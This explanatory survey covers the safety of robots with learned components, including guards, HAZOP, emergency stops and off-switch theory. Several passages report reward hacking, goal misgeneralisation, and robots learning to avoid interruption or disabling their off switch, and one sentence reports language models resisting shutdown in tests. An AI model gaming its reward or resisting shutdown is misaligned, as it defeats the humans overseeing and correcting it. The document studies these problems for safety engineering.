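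Rare situations make this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example from Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail once in a million demands. One has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million demands, while the other has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. If perception failures in streets and homes resemble the second case, fixing each failure as it appears will barely improve the system.

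### A guard in practice: Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) presents a guard built for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's main controller was conventional navigation software, but the guard would work the same way with a learned one. The guard is a very short program whose only rule is to stop the robot if its lidar (a laser rangefinder) measures an obstacle within 5 cm. A second program, between the navigation software and the motors, normally forwards velocity commands but replaces them with zero when the guard signals a stop.

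Benjumea and colleagues checked the guard with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. They proved that whenever the guard registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a model of the second program issues only zero-velocity commands after a stop request. They then had the robot visit three inspection points among cones and barrels in a laboratory, and moved some of the obstacles while it was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

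The tests are encouraging, but the proofs cover less than a machine builder would need. The model checker could not express a deadline, so the property requires only that the robot "eventually" stops, and a robot that stopped after hitting a barrel would satisfy it. The guard records "stopped" once it sends the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped turning. The 5 cm limit is also the same at every speed. With its brakes and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the cart could stop within 5 cm only at speeds below about 0.15 m/s.

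The guard and the navigation software shared the same lidar and computing hardware, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues present the robot as a proof of concept and say a final version should separate the two systems. In simulation, the guard intervened so often that they had to change the navigation settings. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that designers have to develop the main controller and its guard together, because a controller designed without regard to the guard's limits will keep triggering it.

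Other projects show why tests on real hardware matter. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which a team wrote 20 formal requirements. Monitors could detect faults that the team deliberately introduced, but some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment. It also describes a monitor that checked the distance between a gantry robot and a human operator in a simulated warehouse. A simulator can supply the operator's exact position, so such a test can show that the monitor applies its rule correctly, but not that a real robot would find the operator.

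### How much credit should the learned part get?

For Bloomfield and Rushby, the choice between their two perspectives is about how much of the safety argument rests on the learned components. In the pure dependability perspective, none of it does. The main advantage is that the argument still holds if the network is badly trained, has new weights or comes from a supplier who reveals nothing about the training data. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way. The disadvantage is that simple guards tend to intervene late and abruptly, and they cannot handle some hazards.

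Under the pure trustworthiness perspective, engineers rely fully on the learned components for safety after carefully training, testing and restricting them. Good learned perception can recognise danger earlier, which lets the robot respond more gently, such as by slowing down for someone who seems about to step into the aisle. But engineers can't yet show that such perception is accurate enough to meet a strict safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work in this tradition often fails to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much confidence in the components is therefore needed.

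Their preferred designs are near the dependability end but use both. Nuclear plants typically have a normal control system, a limitation system that intervenes to keep the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system is useful even without a strong guarantee of its own, because it makes disruptive emergency shutdowns rarer.

The cart could use the same arrangement. A learned detector would slow it when someone appears 8 m away, and the scanner would stop it if the detector missed that person. An unreliable detector would cause more hard stops but no more injuries, provided the scanner's zone was long enough for the cart to stop from full speed. This is better than relying on either device alone. The trustworthiness perspective is harder to avoid for a home robot that has to be strong, because no simple device can take the scanner's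 place.

### Would a guard work for general AI?

The cart's guard works because a few measurable quantities describe the harm. A collision requires the cart to be moving and close to someone, and the severity of the injury depends largely on speed and force. Engineers can define the safe combinations of these quantities and calculate when the cart must brake to stay within them.

General AI has no comparable boundary. The harm from a piece of advice, a computer program or a chemical design depends on what people do with it, perhaps months later. Nobody can measure how far away that harm is or calculate the last moment when stopping the system would prevent it. People may also keep using the system's earlier outputs after it is stopped.

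Restricting the system's job restores part of the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice application does not need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its developers can block such requests. They can do this, as with guarding a factory cart, because someone has decided what the system is for. The restriction helps less as the range of permitted tasks grows.

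Developers also build guardrails into general-purpose models. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these may be beneficial, but a guardrail inside a model depends on the same internal representation of the world as the behaviour it is meant to check. They recommend external checks that work on a different basis, though they expect even those to give only weak assurance. An external guard for general AI would need its own model of the world in terms people understand, but the AI's abilities might depend on representing the world differently. Matching the two would be like the cart's perception problem, except that the guard would have to recognise harm in general instead of a person in an aisle.

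The two-channel argument would also offer less protection. If a capable system kept trying to do something that its guard blocked, the probability of a dangerous proposal, pA, could approach 1. The bound would then be little lower than pB, the probability that the guard has any fault. A low pB is plausible for a guard that only compares a speed with a distance, but much harder to justify for one that judges whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

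A robot controlled by general AI could cause both kinds of harm. As long as the controller could not alter the guard, limits on speed and force would still reduce collision injuries, however capable the controller was. But the robot could hand someone the wrong pills without exceeding those limits.

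## Which accident problems from general-AI research occur in robot components?

All the main accident problems from general-AI research can occur in a robot's learned components, but not every component can have every problem. A grasping policy learned by trial and error can have all of them. A person detector trained on labelled images avoids some because it takes no actions and earns no reward.

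*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the usual list of accident problems. It uses an office-cleaning robot as its example and sets aside speculation about superintelligence. Designers may specify the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. They may have a good objective that is impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong through unsafe exploration or distributional shift.

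### Side effects

A side effect is damage that a system does because its objective covers only the task. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room that knocks over a vase on the way. The designers could add a penalty for the vase, but they can't list everything a robot might break. In the bin-picking cell, a grasping policy rewarded only for castings picked per minute may scrape the castings along the bin wall.

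Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure such damage in simulation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. These models are broader than a grasping network, but the tasks are ordinary handling jobs. The benchmark takes its tasks from two existing benchmarks and adds checks on the recorded motion, such as whether a contact force exceeded 200 N, whether an object unrelated to the task moved more than 5 mm, and whether a held object tilted more than 15 degrees. It omits a check when the task requires the behaviour, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

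Eighteen models each did 200 trials in each of four sets of tabletop tasks. Fifteen of them had average success rates above 90%, but each of those fifteen broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its trials. In kitchen tasks, each model broke at least one limit in 38% to 56% of its successful trials. Models that succeeded more often were sometimes less safe. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits in fewer trials (72.0% compared with 77.4%).

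These percentages depend heavily on the limits chosen. Fan and colleagues took the 200 N figure from a specification for contact between people and robots, and they call it a proxy because the simulated scenes contained no people. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) count a collision when the robot presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 N, so the same motion could pass one benchmark and fail the other. A machine builder can't use either result as a failure rate for a real robot cell. *OopsieVerse* (2026) also found a gap between success and safety, with a GR00T model often causing damage even when it had a high success rate, although it ran only 30 trials per task.

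A robot can cause damage without colliding with anything. In an example from *SafeStage* (2026), a robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. If it moves the can exactly as instructed, the bottle loses its support.

Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty applies to any difference from the starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make. The penalty works better if it is based on the difference from what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Machine builders have the same difficulty when they choose a safe state for a walking robot.

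The established engineering method is to list the hazards and limit force, speed and reach. This is probably enough in a fixed cell, where a team can inspect what the arm might hit, but a kitchen contains too many fragile things for such a list. Additional controls and training can help there. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) reports that an added control removed most of the collision steps in simulated navigation without making the agents less successful. Fan and colleagues trained one model further with their safety labels, which raised its share of trials within the limits from 85.0% to 90.8%, though about one trial in eleven still fell outside them.

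### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess can turn off its camera instead of cleaning.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with a reward based on people's comparisons of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then added visual cues to help people judge depth.

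Amodei and colleagues call this cause a partially observed goal. The designers want a change in the world, but the reward depends on what a sensor or an observer can detect. Suppose the bin-picking team rewards the policy whenever the gripper tries to close and its fingers stay apart, which normally means they are holding a casting. The policy could then earn its reward by pinching the rim of the bin.

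Williams and Yampolskiy note that a learner prevented from hacking its reward will always get a lower reward. A successful hack raises the training score, so the team can't use that score to detect it. The engineering remedy is to validate the system with a measurement that wasn't used in the reward, such as the weight of what arrives on the conveyor. Amodei and colleagues also suggest combining several rewards, but add that some bad behaviour may affect all of them. Safety engineers would call this a common-cause failure. For example, one hand position could cause false readings from two cameras mounted on the same side.

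In more extreme versions of reward hacking, a system tampers with the mechanism that computes its reward. Most grippers have too narrow a range of actions to do this. Reward hacking is also more manageable once engineers freeze the policy's weights, because any hack the policy has learned then stays the same and an acceptance test can detect it.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system well when the best way to judge its work takes too much time or money to use often. If a grasping policy needs a million practice grasps and an inspector takes ten seconds to judge each one, judging them all would take nearly 2,800 hours. The team will probably inspect a sample and use a faster signal for the rest.

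Researchers have tried using vision-language models, which process images and text together, as a cheaper way to judge robot behaviour. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that the same robot motion can receive contradictory rewards when someone rewords the task. Since the motion is identical, the difference in reward is measurement error, and a policy trained on these rewards would learn partly from the wording.

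Before factory engineers trust a measuring instrument, they have several operators measure the same parts repeatedly and check how much the readings vary. A team could test a reward model in a similar way by having it score one recording under 20 different wordings of the task. If the scores vary by more than the difference between its scores for a good grasp and a poor one, the model is too unreliable to use.

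A narrow component is easier to oversee than general AI because someone can usually say what a correct result looks like. Oversight becomes harder when a defect is discovered late. For example, an inspector might find a hairline crack in a casting days after the gripper squeezed it.

### Unsafe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some may be dangerous. It stops doing this once its policy is frozen, so the problem is limited to training and to machines that keep learning after sale. Amodei and colleagues describe the usual engineering solution of overriding the learner near known dangers. For instance, a learning helicopter can switch to a fixed climbing routine when it gets too close to the ground. A robot arm can practise first in simulation, then behind a fence with its force limited.

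Researchers also build limits into the learning problem itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm searches for a policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is a cost for unwanted events and d is the cost budget. E is the average over many attempts, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Many algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under.

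Keeping within this budget does not limit dangerous failures to a given number per hour. Suppose the budget lets contact exceed a force limit by an average of 1 N per pick, with no discounting. One policy exceeds the limit by 1 N on every pick. Another stays below it on 999 picks and exceeds it by 1,000 N on the next. Both meet the constraint, but at 600 picks an hour the second policy delivers a severe blow every 100 minutes.

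The team could instead set the cost at 1 for each dangerous contact and 0 otherwise. The budget would then limit the average number of dangerous contacts per pick, which converts into a rate per hour. But a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour requires a budget of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per pick. Even if a policy exceeded that budget a thousandfold, a training batch of 10,000 picks would contain no dangerous contact about 98% of the time. After each such batch, the algorithm would record a cost of zero and lower λ, so the constraint would hardly affect training.

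Discounting weakens the limit further. With 20 decisions a second and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a collision at the end of a six-second pick counts 0.3 times as much as one at the start.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions alternatives to optimising average performance, such as optimising the worst case or limiting the probability of very bad results. These would distinguish a policy that occasionally hits hard from one that always presses slightly too hard, but they still need data on rare events. Constrained learning can reduce how often the guard has to intervene, but the claim about failures per hour has to rest on the guard or on much more testing.

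### Distributional shift

Machine builders will find distributional shift familiar, since they already state the conditions in which a machine may operate. Amodei and colleagues want a component that usually still performs well when conditions change, and that detects when it is performing badly. Some of these researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

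Performance can drop for reasons other than distributional shift. Li and colleagues trained three VLA models on 16,000 simulated demonstrations, half of them in cluttered scenes. The best model succeeded in 70% of trials in clean scenes and 61% in cluttered ones. Because the model had trained on clutter, this drop mainly shows that cluttered scenes are harder. To study shift, they changed the test conditions, for example by moving the image up to five pixels between frames or covering the furniture with textures the models had never seen. They also report that policies with near-perfect scores in standard tests can do much worse after modest changes to the camera position, lighting or wording.

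Engineers can sometimes estimate the effect of a shift from old test data by giving more weight to situations that are more common in the new place. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test images show crouching workers, but 10% of the workers who enter a new factory's cell crouch. Each crouching image then counts 100 times, so missing one raises the estimated miss rate by one percentage point. This method can't estimate the miss rate for crouching workers if the old data contains none.

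This method assumes that the same input requires the same output in both places. That is reasonable for a person detector, because a picture of a person should get the same label in any factory. It may fail for a grasping policy, since a casting made of a new alloy could look the same but weigh twice as much. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption untestable, but in this case someone at the factory can test it by weighing a few castings.

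Engineers already define the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and search for triggering conditions as ISO 21448 requires. AI researchers also want the component itself to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector could then slow the arm when an image is unlike anything in its training data, instead of reporting that the cell is empty.

### Goal misgeneralisation

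Later researchers identified a failure under distributional shift called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran skilfully to the end without collecting it. In the training levels, the agent earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level. This was not reward hacking, because the reward had always depended on the coin.

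A grasping policy could go wrong in the same way. The easiest casting to grasp is usually the highest one in the bin, so the policy may learn to grasp whatever is highest. When a worker reaches into the bin, the highest object is the worker's hand, and the robot would grip it firmly. If the unfamiliar scene merely made the policy's grasps inaccurate, the gripper might close on air instead.

"Goal" is a loose word here, because the network may contain no representation of an objective, but the prediction about its behaviour is still useful. It also applies to the detector that finds orange vests instead of people, which computer vision researchers would call shortcut learning. Engineers can address the problem as they would in ordinary experimental design, by separately varying things that used to occur together. Here the team could lay a dummy hand on top of the castings and see whether the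 gripper picks it up. The arm still needs a force limit, because the team can only separate the things they think of.

### From general causes to specific deviations

McDermid and colleagues suggest treating these general concepts as "deviation classes" and using HAZOP to turn them into specific questions about a system. The chemical industry developed HAZOP in the 1970s to analyse flows through pipework. Analysts divide the system into nodes and combine guidewords with each node's attributes, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains. For a pipe, combining the guideword "no" with the attribute "flow" suggests a blockage or an empty tank.

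In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) revised the guidewords for cameras whose software uses machine learning. "No" now covers a missed object, and "as well as" covers an object that isn't there. "Other than" covers a wrong classification, such as when a Tesla's software mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for objects that the software detects in some images but not others, or keeps reclassifying, as it did with the pedestrian in the Uber crash.

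Most of the examples are road vehicles, but the method also works for the bin-picking cell. Suppose a detector reports the position of the nearest person, and the controller slows or stops the arm depending on how close that person is.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The training images include too few crouching workers | The arm keeps moving at full speed | Keep the light curtain; add crouching workers to the training and test images |
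| Late | The training score counts correct frames and gives no credit for early detection | The arm is still moving when the worker reaches it | Score the time to first detection; increase the separation distance |
| False | An automatic labelling tool marked hanging overalls as people | The arm stops needlessly, and workers start to bypass the detector | Check a sample of the labels; require several detections before a stop |
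| Wrong position | Feet were visible in every training image, so the network places people by their lowest visible point | A worker behind the bin seems further away, and the arm slows too late | Add a camera at the side; train with hidden legs |

Concepts from general-AI safety helped to identify the causes of the detector's failures. The failures with crouching workers are a case of distributional shift, and the late detections come from an incomplete objective. The failures with overalls are an oversight problem, because nobody checked every label. The detector's reliance on feet resembles goal misgeneralisation. Unsafe exploration does not apply, because the detector takes no actions.

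The position error can be large. Suppose the camera hangs 3 m above the arm, and the worker stands against the bin, whose rim hides everything below 0.75 m. If the software assumes that the lowest visible point is on the floor, it overestimates the distance by a third, so it places a worker who is 0.6 m away at 0.8 m. An arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.68 m, before allowances, to stop in time. The controller would therefore keep the arm at full speed when the worker was already too close.

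The controls can also conflict. The detector takes 0.2 seconds to confirm a person six times to avoid false detections, and in that time the worker and the arm cover another 0.52 m between them. The team therefore has to review the rows for late and false detections together.

Molloy and McDermid use the completed table to write safety requirements, which can also cover the choice of training data and loss function (the score that training minimises). These requirements could provide the starting point required by AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components.

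The number of combinations to check in HAZOP grows quickly. Ten guidewords, five detector outputs and eight situations already make 400. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns of this growth and notes that the result depends greatly on the analyst's ability. The team also has to know how the system is meant to behave before it can identify deviations. McDermid and colleagues observe that this is easier for conventional systems because their scope is narrow. A person detector also has a narrow scope, so HAZOP should suit it better than it suits a general-purpose model.

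### Are these old problems under new names?

A safety engineer might object that little of this is new. Analysts were using the guideword "as well as" to look for side effects decades before 2016, and the guideword "other than" covers a gripper that closes on a hand.

Machines that adjust themselves are also decades old. Williams and Yampolskiy describe adaptive controllers from the 1970s and 1980s that estimated their own settings during operation. Such a controller could run steadily for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. The steady signal had carried too little information to keep the settings accurate, so they had drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller became stable again. Control engineers therefore already knew that a learning machine needs varied experience and that getting it can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues likewise accept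 that many of the issues they discuss for autonomous systems apply to conventional ones.

The objection is right about the hazards and most of the controls, and some of the replies to it are weak. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that functional safety analysis under ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limits of AI components, but the car industry wrote ISO 21448 to fill that gap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that developers can't rely solely on general software safety methods, and *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) says that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Both claims can be true even if engineers only need to extend their existing methods.

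The objection is less convincing about causes. A mistake in a conventional specification usually does nothing until circumstances happen to trigger it. Training, however, searches for behaviour that scores well, so it tends to find any mistake in the reward that offers an easy way to a high score. More training can make this more likely. Amodei and colleagues argue that many reward hacks share causes, such as partially observed goals, that designers can look for in advance, so the hacks are not just separate errors by individual designers. The guideword "other than" may prompt an analyst to ask whether the gripper could close on the bin, but it does not direct the analyst to the reward function.

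Code analysis is an old method that works well on reward functions, once someone knows to check them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among the basic tools of safety engineering. It is of little use on a network's weights, but a reward function is often a short conventional program that people can read. A reviewer who had not written the gripper's reward function could ask how the fingers might stay apart without a casting between them, and would probably think of the bin's rim within minutes.

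## Is a robot's emergency stop the same problem as an AI off-switch?

For most robots, an emergency stop is a different problem from an AI off-switch. Researchers on general AI worry that a system could have a reason to keep people from switching it off, while engineers who design emergency stops worry about worn contacts, slow brakes and people standing too close. Only the engineers' concerns apply to a learned component with frozen weights, but a component that keeps learning while people interrupt it can learn to avoid being stopped. Emergency stops are much harder to design for walking robots, because a robot that loses power in mid-step falls over.

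### The off-switch game

A system that maximises an objective can't achieve it after someone switches the system off, so it gains by staying on, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people switch it off. An early proposal was to adjust the objective so that the system would be indifferent to its off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a different remedy, which is to make the system uncertain about its objective. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's task is to maximise value to the person, but it does not know U. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

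A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is greater, and on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the person. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −20:

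- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain of 6 comes entirely from the person's knowledge. The robot would gain nothing by waiting if it already knew whether U was positive, or if the person pressed the switch at random, since a random press carries no information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike.

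### What human error does to the result

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is, then waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off as long as e is below 43%. This threshold is high because the robot is very unsure of U, and it would be much lower for a more confident robot.

| Probability that U = +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
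|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the robot in the last row does better by disabling the switch. Disabling it may even be the right choice, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be confident and mistaken, which is when the switch matters most.

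They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow U. The second term is the loss from being overruled at random.

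*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people of limited rationality: the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their model also leaves out other sources of information. A robot that could learn U elsewhere might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide.

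Some language models have failed to comply with shutdown in tests, so the problem is no longer purely theoretical.

### Why the game does not describe a gripper

The off-switch game requires a robot that can disable its switch, estimate the value of its actions and predict how a person will decide. The grasping network in the bin-picking cell can do none of this. It receives an image and outputs a gripper position. When a worker presses the emergency stop, contactors cut the power to the motors, and the network's output cannot close the contactors again. Repeated stops do not change the network's weights.

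The off-switch problem therefore does not meet the first requirement for a transfer, because the failure cannot occur in a frozen grasping network. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that developers should not build AI systems from models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems might disable their off switches. A better reason to add uncertainty estimates to a frozen grasping network is to detect unfamiliar images.

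The arm could still disable its emergency stop by accident, for example by swinging a casting into the button. Engineers prevent this by mounting the button out of the arm's reach. The argument also depends on the stop being hard-wired. If the stop is only a message to the computer that runs the learned policy, a software crash could block it even if the policy has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

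### Learning while people interrupt

A robot that keeps learning can learn to avoid interruptions without knowing what an off switch is. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the unrewarded walk to the door, this lowers the average reward for going out from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers still want the boxes brought in.

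Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as an action that the person forces on the robot, instead of as part of the task. In the warehouse, the forced action might be "return empty-handed". The effect then depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

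- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that when the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and returning empty-handed is worth 0, and that a person forces it to return empty-handed on half of its visits. Ignoring discounting and later steps, Q-learning assigns being outside a value of 1, because it uses only the value of the best action. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, because it averages over the actions the robot took, including the forced returns. Sorting inside is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out while the Sarsa robot stays in.

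Unlike Q-learning, which is off-policy, Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour the robot actually follows, including actions a person forces. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa so that, whenever a person has forced a different action, the next action used in its update, a′, is drawn from the robot's own policy. They prove that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa eventually choose actions as if nobody would ever interrupt again. They also prove a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown.

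These proofs assume that the robot ignores some stop requests, with a probability that shrinks over time. If every request in some situation succeeds, the robot may never learn what would have happened without the stop. One permitted schedule ignores a fraction 1/ln(t) of requests at step t, which is still 7% after a million steps. Other schedules shrink faster, but no emergency stop can deliberately ignore requests. In the bin-picking cell, it is better to let every stop succeed and accept imperfect learning, because the robot does not need to know how well it could have grasped a casting while a worker's arm was in the bin.

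### What follows for the methods used in robotics

Developers typically train walking policies for humanoids with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), according to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026). PPO, an on-policy method, makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected, so a stop that cuts off later rewards counts against the actions before it. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs do not cover methods that search for a policy directly, as PPO does, and the two researchers say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt.

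This seldom matters today, because developers usually train these policies in simulation, where nobody interrupts them, and then freeze the weights. It would matter for a grasping policy that kept learning in the factory. Suppose workers hesitate to enter when the arm swings quickly towards the entrance. Fast swings would then lead to fewer stops and more castings per hour, so PPO would reinforce them, even if the policy had no information about the workers.

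The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy before people work near it. If it has to keep learning, the team could treat each stop like a time limit and credit the policy with the estimated reward for continuing. This removes most of the penalty for being stopped if the estimate is accurate. Deleting the interrupted attempts is less reliable, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators mostly stop the arm during difficult grasps, the remaining data will make those grasps look easier than they are.

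Long and colleagues avoided this problem when they trained a policy for stopping a humanoid. A frozen walking policy moves the simulated robot, and the stop command arrives at a random moment between 0.2 and 1 second after the start. The rewards for stopping apply only after the command. The stop policy can't affect when the command arrives, so it can't learn to avoid or seek one. Random stops are therefore an advantage in training, although in the off-switch game they remove the robot's reason to wait for a person.

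The two theories also differ on what a robot should learn from a stop. The off-switch game treats the stop as evidence about what people want, while Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if it had never happened. Either approach can be right in a factory. If a worker breaks the light curtain to fetch a dropped glove, the stop has nothing to do with the robot's grasp. If an operator presses the button because the gripper is crushing a casting, training should take that into account. A team that trains on factory data therefore needs a record of why each stop happened.

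### When cutting the power causes a fall

Ordinary machines become safe when they lose power, but a walking robot's safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software. Ding and colleagues call the resulting problem for certification the "fail-passive gap". They found it by building a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor partly enclosed the cell, and a light curtain covered the open side.

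When something breaks the curtain, a certified safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless safety protocol. Engineers can assess these steps by the usual methods. The command then reaches software on the robot's own computer, which is not safety-rated, and that software sends a halt command to the manufacturer's walking policy. In the Siemens emergency stop described earlier, two contactors with a known failure rate carried out the stop. Nobody has established a failure rate for the walking policy, so the whole system has no PFHD. Ding and colleagues explicitly do not claim PL e for the complete robot.

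Researchers tested what happens when a robot loses contact with its safety controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its wired connection and stopped the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is a good result for a demonstration, but 12 trials without a fall show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 22% of such stops end in one.

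How long a humanoid takes to stop depends partly on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it first has to put that foot down in the right place. Stopping more abruptly can make it fall, so a faster stop is not always safer. A robot arm without power stays stopped, but a humanoid standing still remains dangerous because a sensor could fail a minute later and make it fall while a worker is bending down beside it.

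Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this halt to stop category 1, in which the machine brakes and then loses power. It seems closer to category 2, in which the power stays on after the stop, because the robot needs power to stay standing.

### How far away people would have to stay

Ding and colleagues list how long each stage of the stop can take. The longest times are:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
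| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input to the safety controller | 10 ms |
| Safety controller | 40 ms |
| Wireless transmission | 39 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 1,120 ms |

For a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, the older ISO 13855 formula gives a separation of 1,600 × 1.12 + 128 = 1,920 mm, more than three times the 608 mm for the bin-picking arm.

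If the open side is one of the cell's long sides, the cell is only 1.5 m deep. With the curtain at the edge, even a robot standing against the back would be too close to it. If the open side is a short one, the robot could use the 1.08 m farthest from the curtain, but only if it never walked towards the curtain. Walking towards it at 0.5 m/s, the robot could cover up to 0.56 m before stopping, which would leave 0.52 m of usable space. At 1 m/s, none would be left.

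Engineers could move the curtain outwards and fence off the floor in between. Along a long side, this would add almost 5.8 m² to a cell of 4.5 m². The margin should be even larger. If the wireless link fails just as someone walks in, the robot may take up to 192 ms to detect the loss, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to about 2.2 m. A fall could also extend the robot's reach by roughly its own height.

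A faster light curtain would barely help, because the robot's halt takes up nearly 90% of the total time. If the robot could always stop in 0.3 seconds, the distance would shrink to 800 mm. Until then, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the walking speed, limiting how often the robot has to stop, and using physical protection against falls. For a simple task such as moving a cube between two stations, a fixed arm is safer because it needs no power to stay stopped.

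### Predicting whether a stop will work

Researchers have begun to train monitors that estimate, at each moment, whether the robot could still stop safely. Such a monitor could trigger the stop before the robot gets into a position from which it cannot recover. It would serve the same purpose as the braking formula in the cart's guard, but would use a learned estimate instead.

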